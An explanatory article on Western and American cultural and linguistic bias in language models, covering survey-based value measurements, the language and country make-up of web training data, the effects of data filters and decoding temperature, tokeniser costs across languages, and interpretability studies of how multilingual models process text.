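# Cultural and linguistic bias in language models toward a Western and Californian voice and worldview

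## What it means for a model to have a default voice and worldview

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write in dozens of languages and take on almost any style or point of view on request. Often the prompt specifies no culture, place, dialect or style, and what the model says or assumes in that case is its default. Cultural and linguistic bias means that these defaults lean toward some societies and away from others. Researchers who measure this bias mostly call it Western, and some call it American. "Californian" is a looser term for the style and values of educated, liberal professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters.

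Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than thirty years, describes an example in *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (2026). A friend in Indonesia asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. The reply, in flawless Indonesian and a suitable tone, advised the friend to put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who would not respect his boundaries. Barkin objects that only the wording of the advice was Indonesian, because Indonesian social life gives more weight to consensus, harmony and the family as a whole.

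This is a second-hand anecdote. Barkin gives no transcript, model version or date for the exchange, and an Indonesian friend or counsellor might sometimes say the same thing. The case is still useful because it separates several things that usually occur together in a human speaker.

### Language, register, dialect and worldview

The reply was in Indonesian, and nobody faulted the language. Register is the style of language that suits a situation, such as formal, chatty or therapeutic. Barkin also found the tone appropriate, although talk of "boundaries" arguably belongs to the register of American counselling. A dialect is the variety of a language used in a region or social group, with its own grammar, vocabulary and spelling, as in British and American English. Worldview means the values and background assumptions behind an answer. If Barkin is right, the reply went wrong in its worldview,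 because it treated the person asking as an individual with preferences to defend and treated family ties as open to renegotiation.

Fluent Indonesian is weak evidence that a model has an Indonesian worldview. It is fair evidence in a person, because someone who speaks the language faultlessly has usually spent years among Indonesians.

The mismatch can occur without translation. An early 2024 article in The Conversation describes giving ChatGPT a story in 2023 about a couple who left a four per cent tip in a Madrid restaurant. ChatGPT suggested that they were frugal, short of money or unhappy with the service, which makes sense in a country where people tip 15 to 25 per cent but not in Spain, where people tip very little. By early 2024, ChatGPT was pointing out the cultural difference when asked to judge a tip. The article leaves open whether OpenAI had patched this behaviour or a newer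 model had learned more. Either way, a default can disappear between versions, so a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

A model cannot tell which country a question is about from its language alone. French is an official language of 29 countries, as Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) note in *Location Not Found*, and those countries differ in their laws, measurements and infrastructure. A question in French about when the tax year ends therefore has no single correct answer. The model has to guess, list several answers or ask which country the user means.

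### A default is different from an inability

A model that gives an American answer to an Indonesian question may not have learned the local answer, or it may have learned it but not use it. One test is to name the country in the question and see whether the answer changes.

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o answers orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answers green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. They call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap, and they measured it in seven models, including GPT-4o. Each question offered two options, such as a common American name and a common Russian one. The gap was a model's score in English, with a sentence like "I live in Russia" before the question, minus its score in the local language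 without that sentence. It usually exceeded ten percentage points, and it reached 68 for Aya-8b, a small multilingual model, in Bengali.

That measure is imperfect because a model that reads Bengali badly will also show a large gap between English and Bengali. But when Veselovsky and colleagues put a single local word, such as the name of a dish, a city or a currency, in front of the question, the gap shrank greatly in every model and language. One word cannot teach a model a culture, so much of the knowledge must have been in the models already.

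Barkin ran a less formal version of the test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Indonesian word *malu* is usually translated as "shame", but anthropologists describe something closer to a shared awareness of one's place among other people, such as what stops a person from speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models included this social side when Barkin asked for a definition, but when a scenario only used the word, all three treated *malu* as a private emotion. One typical answer recommended self-reflection and confidence-building.

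Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish what a model can answer from what it assumes. To test the assumptions, they wrote 44 questions on subjects such as the emergency phone number, the legal drinking age and the date of the constitution. They asked 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, these questions in twelve languages without mentioning a country. Counting every American answer would overstate the bias, because other countries sometimes share the same answer (the dataset gives 21 as the drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States). So they subtracted the rate at which the American answer would be right by coincidence. In the eleven languages other than English, the American answer appeared in about 50 per cent of responses, compared with a coincidence rate of about 26 per cent.

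Much of the excess was fairly mild, since in 17.5 per cent of responses the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. In another 6.5 per cent, it gave the American answer instead of the local one. A user in Seoul who asks for her country's dialling code loses little if the answer also includes the American one. But a French user who asks when "the constitution" was signed and reads about Philadelphia in 1787 has received a wrong answer.

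Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, a set of personal dilemmas and opened each with a sentence saying which of twelve countries the user was writing from. The model adjusted its rhetoric to the country, but the substance of its advice did not measurably change. Ignorance of Japan or Nigeria is unlikely to explain this. The model may be applying values from its training to all users alike. If so, "default" is a slightly weak word for them, since a default should change when the user supplies the missing context.

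### How developers make an assistant

A model could first acquire a worldview in pretraining, the initial stage of its development. Developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it learns to predict each next piece of text in a huge collection from what precedes it. The resulting base model continues text in the manner of its sources, so it takes on their assumptions as well as their grammar. An extreme case is Talkie, a model whose training text all dates from before 1931. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes tests by *The Economist* in which Talkie's answers rated God as extremely important and expressed great pride in being a citizen of Great Britain.

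A base model is a poor assistant, since it may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining, makes it a useful one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully. In preference training, human or AI raters compare answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Developers commonly train a second model, a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, so that it can score far more answers than people could read. Some also write a constitution, a set of principles that the model uses to evaluate and revise its own answers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced this method.

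The last layer is the system prompt, an instruction that the developer or a company using the model places before the user's first message. It does not change the model's weights, and anyone with access can rewrite it quickly.

These stages affect a model differently, and researchers can look for each stage's effects by comparing a model with and without it. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had been through post-training, and found more American answers after tuning in every model family they tested. They attribute the increase to helpfulness, because tuned models list more alternatives, and the American one is usually among them. When Pourdavood removed the system prompt from the survey questions, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often but expressed the same values when it answered, which suggests that those values come from the weights.

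### WEIRD populations and the cultural map

Researchers need a record of what people in different societies think before they can say that a model leans toward one society. Psychologists had already faced a similar problem, because much of their research relied on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, who are often unusual by world standards.

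Researchers usually measure a model's worldview against the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has covered nearly 100 countries, according to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024). Interviewers ask random samples of adults mostly the same questions, in each country's official languages. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the results, along with those of a sister survey in Europe, to build a cultural map. They took national answers to ten questions and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find the two dimensions that capture most of the difference between countries. The map plots each country as a point on these two dimensions.

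The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. One of its questions is "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. One of its questions is whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful, and trust counts toward self-expression. Our World in Data (2024) reports that more than 60 per cent of people in the Nordic countries say that most people can be trusted, compared with as few as 5 per cent in Colombia and Peru.

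The axis covers more than trust, and it also applies to Barkin's family dispute. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes it as showing how free individuals are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. Advice to set boundaries and, if necessary, leave relatives behind is far toward the self-expression end.

Researchers place a model on the map by giving it the ten questions and treating its answers like a country's, but the resulting position is less reliable than a country's. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put the questions to twelve models in English and changed only the tone of the accompanying instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative. One of them, Mistral-7B, moved 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. With that much noise, researchers can still place a model in a broad region of the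 map, but they may not be able to tell whether it is closer to Germany than to the United States.

### Three rival claims

People who call language models biased toward the West can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The broadest claim is that models are Western. If so, their answers should be closer to those of people in western Europe and the English-speaking countries than to those of people elsewhere, without being especially close to any one of these countries. It would be evidence against the claim if a model's answers changed with the language of the question, resembling Egyptians' answers in Arabic and Japanese people's answers in Japanese.

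A narrower claim is that models are specifically American, or even Californian. Testing for American values requires questions on which the United States differs from the rest of the West. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that the United States is more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies, though it falls just as firmly on the self-expression side of the map. A model with average American values should therefore place more importance on God and national pride than a German or a Swede would. In Pourdavood's results, however, Claude Sonnet 4 is closest to Germany, and the United States ranks only fourteenth. Models still give American answers about drinking ages and phone numbers far too often, but a model can assume American facts and habits without sharing the average American's values.

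The Californian version limits the same claim to one class in one region. National averages can hardly test it, because a secular, self-expressive professional in San Francisco and an average Swede may land close together on the map. Barkin, in an announcement by the University of Puget Sound, predicts a "predominantly elite, secular, and American voice", which describes only some Americans. To support the Californian version, a study would have to find that models are closer to that group than to either Americans at large or educated, secular Europeans. Style might be better evidence than values if readers in London or Lagos notice regional features in the prose.

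The third claim is that models hold positions no human population holds. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models it tested lie farther from their nearest country than any two countries lie from each other. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) proposes a "Machine Culture" that neither reflects the developers' culture nor simulates the users'.

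Whether a model's worldview falls outside the human range depends on whether it is compared with countries or with smaller groups and individuals. One of the ten map questions asks how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 to 10. GPT-4o and three other models in Nguyen and Ahmad's panel answered 10 every time. No country averages 10, because every country contains people who disagree, but many individuals would give that answer. A Bay Area professional's answers might also fall outside every national average, so a model with a Californian worldview and one that matches no human population could look identical on a chart of countries. To tell them apart, researchers need to compare the models with groups and individuals within countries, and check whether anyone holds a model's whole combination of answers.

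## Which languages, places and people the training text comes from

Much of the pretraining text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies public web pages and gives the copies away. Its archive holds more than 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and its October 2026 crawl alone contains 2.16 billion. Developers change whose writing a model learns from when they discard a large part of these crawls and when they add other sources such as books, scientific papers and code.

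### Languages in the crawl

English takes up a little under half of a typical crawl. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) found that in a sample of 100,000 of the longer documents, 43.0 per cent were in English, 9.8 per cent in Russian and 6.4 per cent in German. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of pages with its share of speakers worldwide. English has 42.1 per cent of the pages and 18.5 per cent of speakers. Chinese has 5.6 per cent of the pages and 14.3 per cent of speakers, and Arabic has 0.7 per cent of the pages and 4.1 per cent of speakers.

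Higher figures for English still circulate, but they are mostly old and count websites rather than pages. The Conversation gave 59 per cent for January 2023. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* lists 57.7 per cent for that month and 49.6 per cent for February 2026.

OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) gives a far lower figure for English, 22 per cent of the pages on the million most visited sites. OBDILCI, which studies languages on the internet, argues that earlier methods favoured English because they neglected sites that exist in several languages. It may be right about the web, but a model learns from the pages a crawler downloads, so the crawl's own figures matter more for training.

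### Languages in the training sets

Few developers publish the languages in their training sets, so Takase and Honda estimated them from the models' output. They gave each base model only the marker that opens a text, had it generate 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and ran a language detector on the results. They assumed that a model with nothing to respond to will write in each language about as often as that language appeared in its training text. They checked this on Llama 2, a 2023 model for which the developer, Meta, published each language's share of the training data. The estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the published one, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model.

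The table gives their percentages for open models from 2024 and 2025, with the crawl and Llama 2 for comparison.

| Text or model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba, China) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 (Google, US) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japan) | 63.4 | 0.1 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, US) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
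| Llama 2 (published figures) | 89.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 9.8 |

I would treat these percentages as approximate. A rank correlation tests the order of the languages, not the size of their shares, and the detector recognises only human languages, so it may have counted programming code as English. Still, the gap between 43 per cent and 73 or 92 per cent is too wide for either problem to explain easily. Older disclosures fit the pattern. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) reports that English made up about 92.65 per cent of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and nearly 90 per cent for Claude 2.

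Developers, including those in China and Japan, have built training sets with a much larger share of English than the web they draw on. Takase and Honda suggest that developers who want high scores have little reason to seek out Thai or Bengali text, because scores on tests that do not depend on language, such as school mathematics, rise with the total amount of training, whatever language it is in.

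The amount of text drops very quickly for smaller languages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, a multilingual dataset drawn from Common Crawl, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. *TokEval* (2026) fully describes a small research mix that is much more balanced than most, with 36.9 per cent English web text and 33.4 per cent web text in 30 other languages. Even so, it contains 266 times as much Russian as Tamil, and Indonesian makes up 0.9 per cent.

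Even a low share of the training data can be a great deal of text. *FineWeb2* (2025), a large public collection of web text in languages other than English, has about 60 billion words of Indonesian, which is plenty for learning faultless grammar. A model could learn to write Indonesian from those pages but take most of its ideas about family disputes from the far larger English part of its training data. That would produce the kind of answer that Barkin's friend received.

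### Countries behind the English pages

The Conversation article says that the vast majority of English text online comes from users in the United States. The measurements support something weaker.

Web addresses are the crudest evidence of where the text comes from. In Common Crawl's figures for 2026, European endings such as .de and .fr account for 29.7 per cent of pages, Asian endings for 8.9 per cent and African endings for 0.6 per cent. But 45 per cent of pages have .com or .net addresses, which aren't tied to any country and which most American sites use.

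In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) located the servers hosting a sample of 175,000 pages from C4, an English training set that Google researchers had made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. They found that 51.3 per cent of the pages were hosted in the United States. India had only 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03 per cent, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably overstate the American share and understate the Nigerian one, because a business in Lagos may well rent a server in Virginia.

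What people write about themselves is better evidence. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites with an "about" page and used the places named there to assign a country to 63 per cent of them. Most of these came from the United States and the United Kingdom. India was third, ahead of Canada and Australia, which suggests that the server count had missed a lot of Indian writing.

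Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British spellings and counted them in six pretraining sets. The average share of American spellings ranged from 73 per cent in Wikipedia to 87 per cent in a collection of books. Schools in India, Nigeria and Australia teach mainly British conventions, so the remaining 13 to 27 per cent includes writing from those countries as well as Britain. But spelling is an imperfect guide to where writers come from, because many people who have never been to America use American spellings.

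The United States is clearly the largest single source of English training text, but half is a more defensible guess for its share than nearly all. None of these methods can distinguish text written in San Francisco from text written in Cleveland, so they provide no direct evidence that models are Californian.

### How filters work and what they remove

A raw crawl is full of menus, duplicates, advertising and pornography, so developers filter it before training. C4's developers, for example, used simple rules to delete every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark. They also dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with placeholder text, and pages that a detector did not rate as English with at least 99 per cent probability. They dropped any page containing a word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words, originally compiled to keep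 a search engine from suggesting them.

This last rule, the blocklist, removed about 30 million pages and a fifth of the remaining text. When Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of the removed pages by topic, only 31 per cent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, law and politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage.

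The blocklist also removed pages in some dialects at higher rates than others. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, trained on tweets from known locations, to label each page with its most likely variety of American English. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the pages labelled African American English, 32 per cent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, and 6.2 per cent of those labelled White-aligned. A model trained on tweets labels web pages imprecisely, but its errors would have to be very lopsided to produce a gap this large.

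A filter that removes a larger share of a smaller group's pages makes a collection more unequal. As a hypothetical example, suppose a crawl has 900 pages by group A and 100 by group B, and a filter keeps 60 per cent of A's pages and 30 per cent of B's. That leaves 540 and 30, so the ratio of A's pages to B's rises from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, and B's share falls from 10 per cent to about 5. In general, a filter multiplies the old ratio by the ratio of the shares it keeps from each group, here 60/30, or 2. A second filter with the same rates would leave 324 pages and 9, a ratio of 36 to 1. This can happen without anyone intending it, and each filter may look mild on its own.

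By the same arithmetic, nearly all of the scarcity of African American English in C4 existed before the blocklist was applied. The blocklist kept 93.8 per cent of White-aligned pages and 58 per cent of African American English pages, which widened the gap between them by a factor of about 1.6. African American English ended up as 0.07 per cent of C4, and would have been roughly 0.11 per cent without the blocklist.

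**Quality classifiers.** For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered crawled web pages by how closely they resembled text it had chosen as a model of good writing. It trained a simple classifier to distinguish that text from a random sample of the crawl by the words and phrases in each. The classifier then scored every page in the crawl, and pages with high scores were more likely to enter the training set. This filtering and the removal of duplicates cut the crawl data from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

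The filter's results depend on the text used to build it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter with Wikipedia, a large collection of e-books, and web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and upvoted at least three times. The BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* were the largest sources of these web pages. In 2016, 71 per cent of Reddit's users were male, 59 per cent were under 30, and 43 per cent called themselves liberal and 19 per cent conservative.

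Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of GPT-3's training-data quality filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles scored higher when the school was large and in an urban area with expensive homes and many college graduates. An opinion piece wholly about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points above one about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about 5 points. The scores did not correlate with other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sites or literary prizes.

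This is some of the better evidence that pretraining favours the prose of one social class. It fits educated, urban, liberal America better than America as a whole, although two of the top four sources are British. The filter also marks down text that uses "I" and "you", so it would be unlikely to produce a chatty Californian assistant.

**Filters across countries.** The school newspapers were all American, so they could not show how filters treat English from other countries. Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on their 10.3 million websites. One widely used set of rules, from DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher, checks things like page length, repetition and the number of symbols. Its removal rates differed little between regions: 26 per cent of sites from North America and northern Europe, 30 per cent from southern Asia and 31 per cent from eastern Asia. Language detectors treat each page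 as being in one language, so they can reject English from countries where people mix it with another language.

Occupation made more difference than region. The Gopher rules removed 42 per cent of jewellery designers' sites but only 16 or 17 per cent of those by counsellors, hypnotherapists, executive coaches and psychotherapists, probably because designers post pictures and product lists while therapists write paragraphs. This would tilt the remaining text slightly toward the language of therapy. Lucy and colleagues studied the filters, not models trained on the filtered text, so it is unknown whether any of these differences affect a chatbot's advice.

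### What pipelines do now

These audits describe training sets from 2019 to 2023. The main change since then, at least in public work, is that languages other than English get their own filters. *FineWeb2* adapts its processing to each language, so pages in Thai or Finnish do not have to pass filters designed for English. It covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, with over 3 trillion words, while its English counterpart, FineWeb, has over 15 trillion tokens, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). In December 2024, Common Crawl also tried to widen the supply of text by starting to ask speakers of other languages to submit web addresses for it to visit.

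More text in a language does not necessarily add more of its speakers' views, because some of that text may come from state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* searched both FineWeb collections for state media and found more than 10,000 pages from each of the 136 countries. For a small language with an active government press, official views could make up a noticeable part of the training text.

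Developers also train models on synthetic text, meaning text that other models wrote. Wilson and colleagues report that around 40 per cent of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to train Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic. Even developers who try to avoid synthetic text now get some of it from the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 per cent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, based on running AI detectors on 5.1 million pages and correcting for the detectors' errors. The share was near zero before 2022 and is now rising by about 8 percentage points a year. It is higher in English than in other languages.

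So some of a new model's default voice may come from older models rather than from any human population. The effect is probably smaller than the 24 per cent figure suggests. The share was 27.5 per cent on the web's least-linked sites but 11.6 per cent on the most central ones, and a filter that favours text resembling Wikipedia and newspapers would tend to select more from the central sites.

### From shares of text to answers

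Even if a model learned the exact proportions of opinion in its training text, its answers might not reflect them. An article in The Conversation describes telling ChatGPT a story in which guests arrive for dinner at 8:30 p.m. ChatGPT offered reasons why they were late, though the story never said when the hosts expected them, presumably because it assumed an American dinner time of six.

Suppose that a model has learned three possible dinner times and gives them probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and each answer counts as a single token.) Software then has to choose one. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how strongly it favours the likelier answers. It replaces each probability pᵢ with

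qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the software squares each probability, which gives 0.36, 0.0625 and 0.0225, and divides by their sum, 0.445. The three answers then have probabilities of about 81, 14 and 5 per cent. Under greedy decoding, which corresponds to a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely answer, so the other two never appear.

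A modest majority in the training text can therefore turn into a near-universal default. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) lists earlier studies that used temperatures from 0 to 1.0, most often 0.7. At 0.7, the example comes out at about 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Some of the unanimity that makes models look unlike any human population in survey studies could come from this setting. But temperature can only exaggerate an existing lead, so it cannot explain why the American answer was ahead in the first place.

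### The data-composition hypothesis

The usual explanation for that lead is the make-up of the training text. According to The Conversation, models learn about the world from English texts by American web users and so acquire a Western or American perspective. The strong form of this hypothesis is that the make-up of the data alone determines a model's defaults, which match the mix of people who wrote its training text.

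The hypothesis does quite well for knowledge. Takase and Honda compared models on quizzes about Japanese culture and found that scores rose with the logarithm of the amount of training on Japanese text, and did not depend much on training in other languages. One version of Llama 3.1 with extra Japanese training scored 65.5 on a quiz where the original had scored 27.5. However, the trend accounts for only a little over half of the variation between models.

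A model's values are harder to trace to its pretraining text. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by David Rozado in which assistants leaned to the political left while their base models were fairly neutral. Some of that neutrality may be noise, because base models answer questionnaires badly, but the result points to post-training as a source of the lean. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models gave more American answers after tuning, which also points to post-training.

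Czolgowski and Iyasele also tested the hypothesis more directly by asking three open models, from the United States, Poland and China, to answer World Values Survey questions as 63 types of people from those countries. They then measured how far the models' answers were from those of real respondents. No model did best on its home country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, was further from Chinese respondents than either of the others.

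Qwen 3's mostly English training may partly explain why a model of Chinese origin did not come closer to the Chinese answers. But Gemma 3 did come closer, with an estimated 3 per cent of Chinese text to Qwen 3's 23. Size is a better explanation, since the Qwen model had 4 billion parameters and the other two had 11 and 12 billion, and a small model may be worse at playing a part. Imitating a Chinese pensioner on request is also a different task from answering with no country specified.

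If the hypothesis is right, a model trained mostly on Chinese should stay secular but give less weight to self-expression, because China is highly secular on the cultural map but lies further toward survival values than western Europe does. For example, it might take duties to parents more seriously when someone asks about a family quarrel. A model trained mostly on Arabic should also give less weight to self-expression, and should rate God as much more important than current models do, because Arab countries are on both the survival and traditional sides of the map. Both models' shifts should grow with the share of Chinese or Arabic text and appear in the base model, before any post-training.

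The text would have to be written by Chinese or Arabic speakers, though. Arabic makes up 0.7 per cent of the crawl, so a developer may be tempted to add more by translating English pages. A model trained on those translations could be fluent in Arabic and still have learned its values from Americans.

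## How models process languages other than English

The language mix shapes a model even before pretraining, because developers first build its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Most tokenisers use a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes as tokens and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens. When the sample is mostly English, most joins produce English words, and text in many other scripts stays in fragments.

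### One sentence in two languages

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages. One part of it reads "I'm a new type of language model". OpenAI's older tokeniser, the one for GPT-4, keeps ordinary English words whole:

I / 'm / a / new / type / of / language / model

The same tokeniser cuts Hindi into about one token per character, as Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam found in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026). The Hindi version therefore comes out roughly like this:

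म / ै / ं / ए / क / न / ए / प / ् / र / क / ा / र / क / ा / भ / ा / ष / ा / म / ॉ / ड / ल / ह / ू / ँ

With OpenAI's earlier tokeniser, the same greeting took 27 tokens in English, 90 in Hindi and 159 in Telugu. In May 2024, OpenAI introduced a tokeniser with twice the vocabulary, which reduced the counts to 24, 31 and 45. OpenAI kept this tokeniser for the GPT-5 models.

The gap is wider in longer texts. On 2,009 professionally translated sentences, Arimbur and colleagues found that the newer tokeniser needed 1.57 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, 5.01 times as many for Odia and 13.7 times as many for Santali. Researchers call this ratio the token premium. The table gives the premiums that Serval (2026) measured for translated news in *The Invisible Language Tax*.

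| Language | OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | Llama 3 | Qwen 3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.52 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 |

Chinese takes fewer tokens than English on DeepSeek's tokeniser, so a language's token premium over English depends heavily on the developer's choices. Serval tested this by training small tokenisers that differed only in how much French their sample contained. Raising the French share from zero to a quarter cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it further to three quarters reduced the French token count by only another 2.3 per cent and increased the English count by 3.8 per cent.

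A language written in Latin script can still have a high premium. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) puts Yoruba, which uses Latin script, at 3.1 on OpenAI's newer tokeniser, and Amharic, which has its own script, at 6.8. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) also found that Yoruba had the highest premium of the languages it tested on that tokeniser. It warns that people who run free models offline need more tokens, because Bengali had a premium of about 4.5 on Qwen 2.5 and Mistral but 1.56 on GPT-4o. This may not apply to all free models, since Gemma 3 is also free to download and handles Hindi better than GPT-4o does.

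Companies that build on these models usually pay by the token. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly bill for a customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats on GPT-4o. At list prices from November 2026, it would be 56,640 rupees (about 600 dollars) in English, 102,829 in Marathi and 283,601 in Odia. Switching to a cheaper model can cut the bill by a larger factor than switching languages, since the same English chats cost one sixteenth as much on Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. People with a flat subscription may pay the same in any language, but in languages that need more tokens they still wait longer for each answer and can fit less text into the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle at once. Serval calculates that 128,000 tokens of French convey only as much as 81,000 to 98,000 tokens of English.

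### Reading the middle layers

Tokenisation determines which pieces a model receives, but not what it does with them. A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through dozens of layers that each adjust it. After the last layer, it multiplies the vector h by a matrix U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

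p = softmax(U h)

Researchers can apply this last step to the vector from a middle layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. This technique is called the logit lens.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens, which turns a model's intermediate layers into word predictions, on Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text. When they asked for the Chinese translation of the French word *fleur*, the middle layers gave "flower", and only the last layers gave 花. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the first 40 gave nothing recognisable. English words were then the most likely predictions until about layer 70, and Chinese words were the most likely in the last ten layers.

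Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model works in a "concept space", where the concept of a flower lies closer to the English word than to the French or Chinese one. They resisted the conclusion that the model translated French into English and then into Chinese, even though the results look that way. Most of each middle-layer vector pointed in directions that barely affect the choice of the next word, so the lens could not read them.

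The tasks were very simple, and each had a single correct word as its answer. The tokeniser may also have contributed to the detour through English. When the model only had to repeat a word, Chinese appeared alongside English instead of after it, and Chinese was the only language in which every test word was a single token.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four open models freely write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the earlier layers. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in those layers before it wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. English equivalents did not appear for grammatical words such as *du* and *le*.

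The figures are cleanest for Mandarin, because none of its words are spelled as in English. The share of Mandarin words that passed through English was 71 per cent in Gemma 2, 69 per cent in Mixtral, 55 per cent in Llama 3.1 and 41 per cent in Aya-23. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four, which suggests that models trained on a more varied mix of languages pass fewer words through English.

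Schut and colleagues also pushed the models' output toward chosen topics by adding steering vectors to a middle layer. The vector for animals, for example, was the average vector for sentences about animals minus the average for other sentences. Vectors made from English sentences worked better than vectors made from sentences in the language the model was writing.

### An English pivot or a shared space

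These results have two possible interpretations. One is that English serves as a pivot, meaning the model works out in English what it will write and then translates it. The other is that the model works with concepts shared by all its languages, though English has a privileged place among those languages.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) supports the second reading. The researchers broke down the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns that respond to particular concepts, and traced how the features affect one another. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same features for smallness and oppositeness activated a feature for largeness, which the model then turned into a word in the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym"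 taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question.

The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, so a larger model may depend less on any one language. But Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found much the same arrangement in models they trained on different mixes of languages. Those models used very similar features across languages and separate mechanisms to produce each one.

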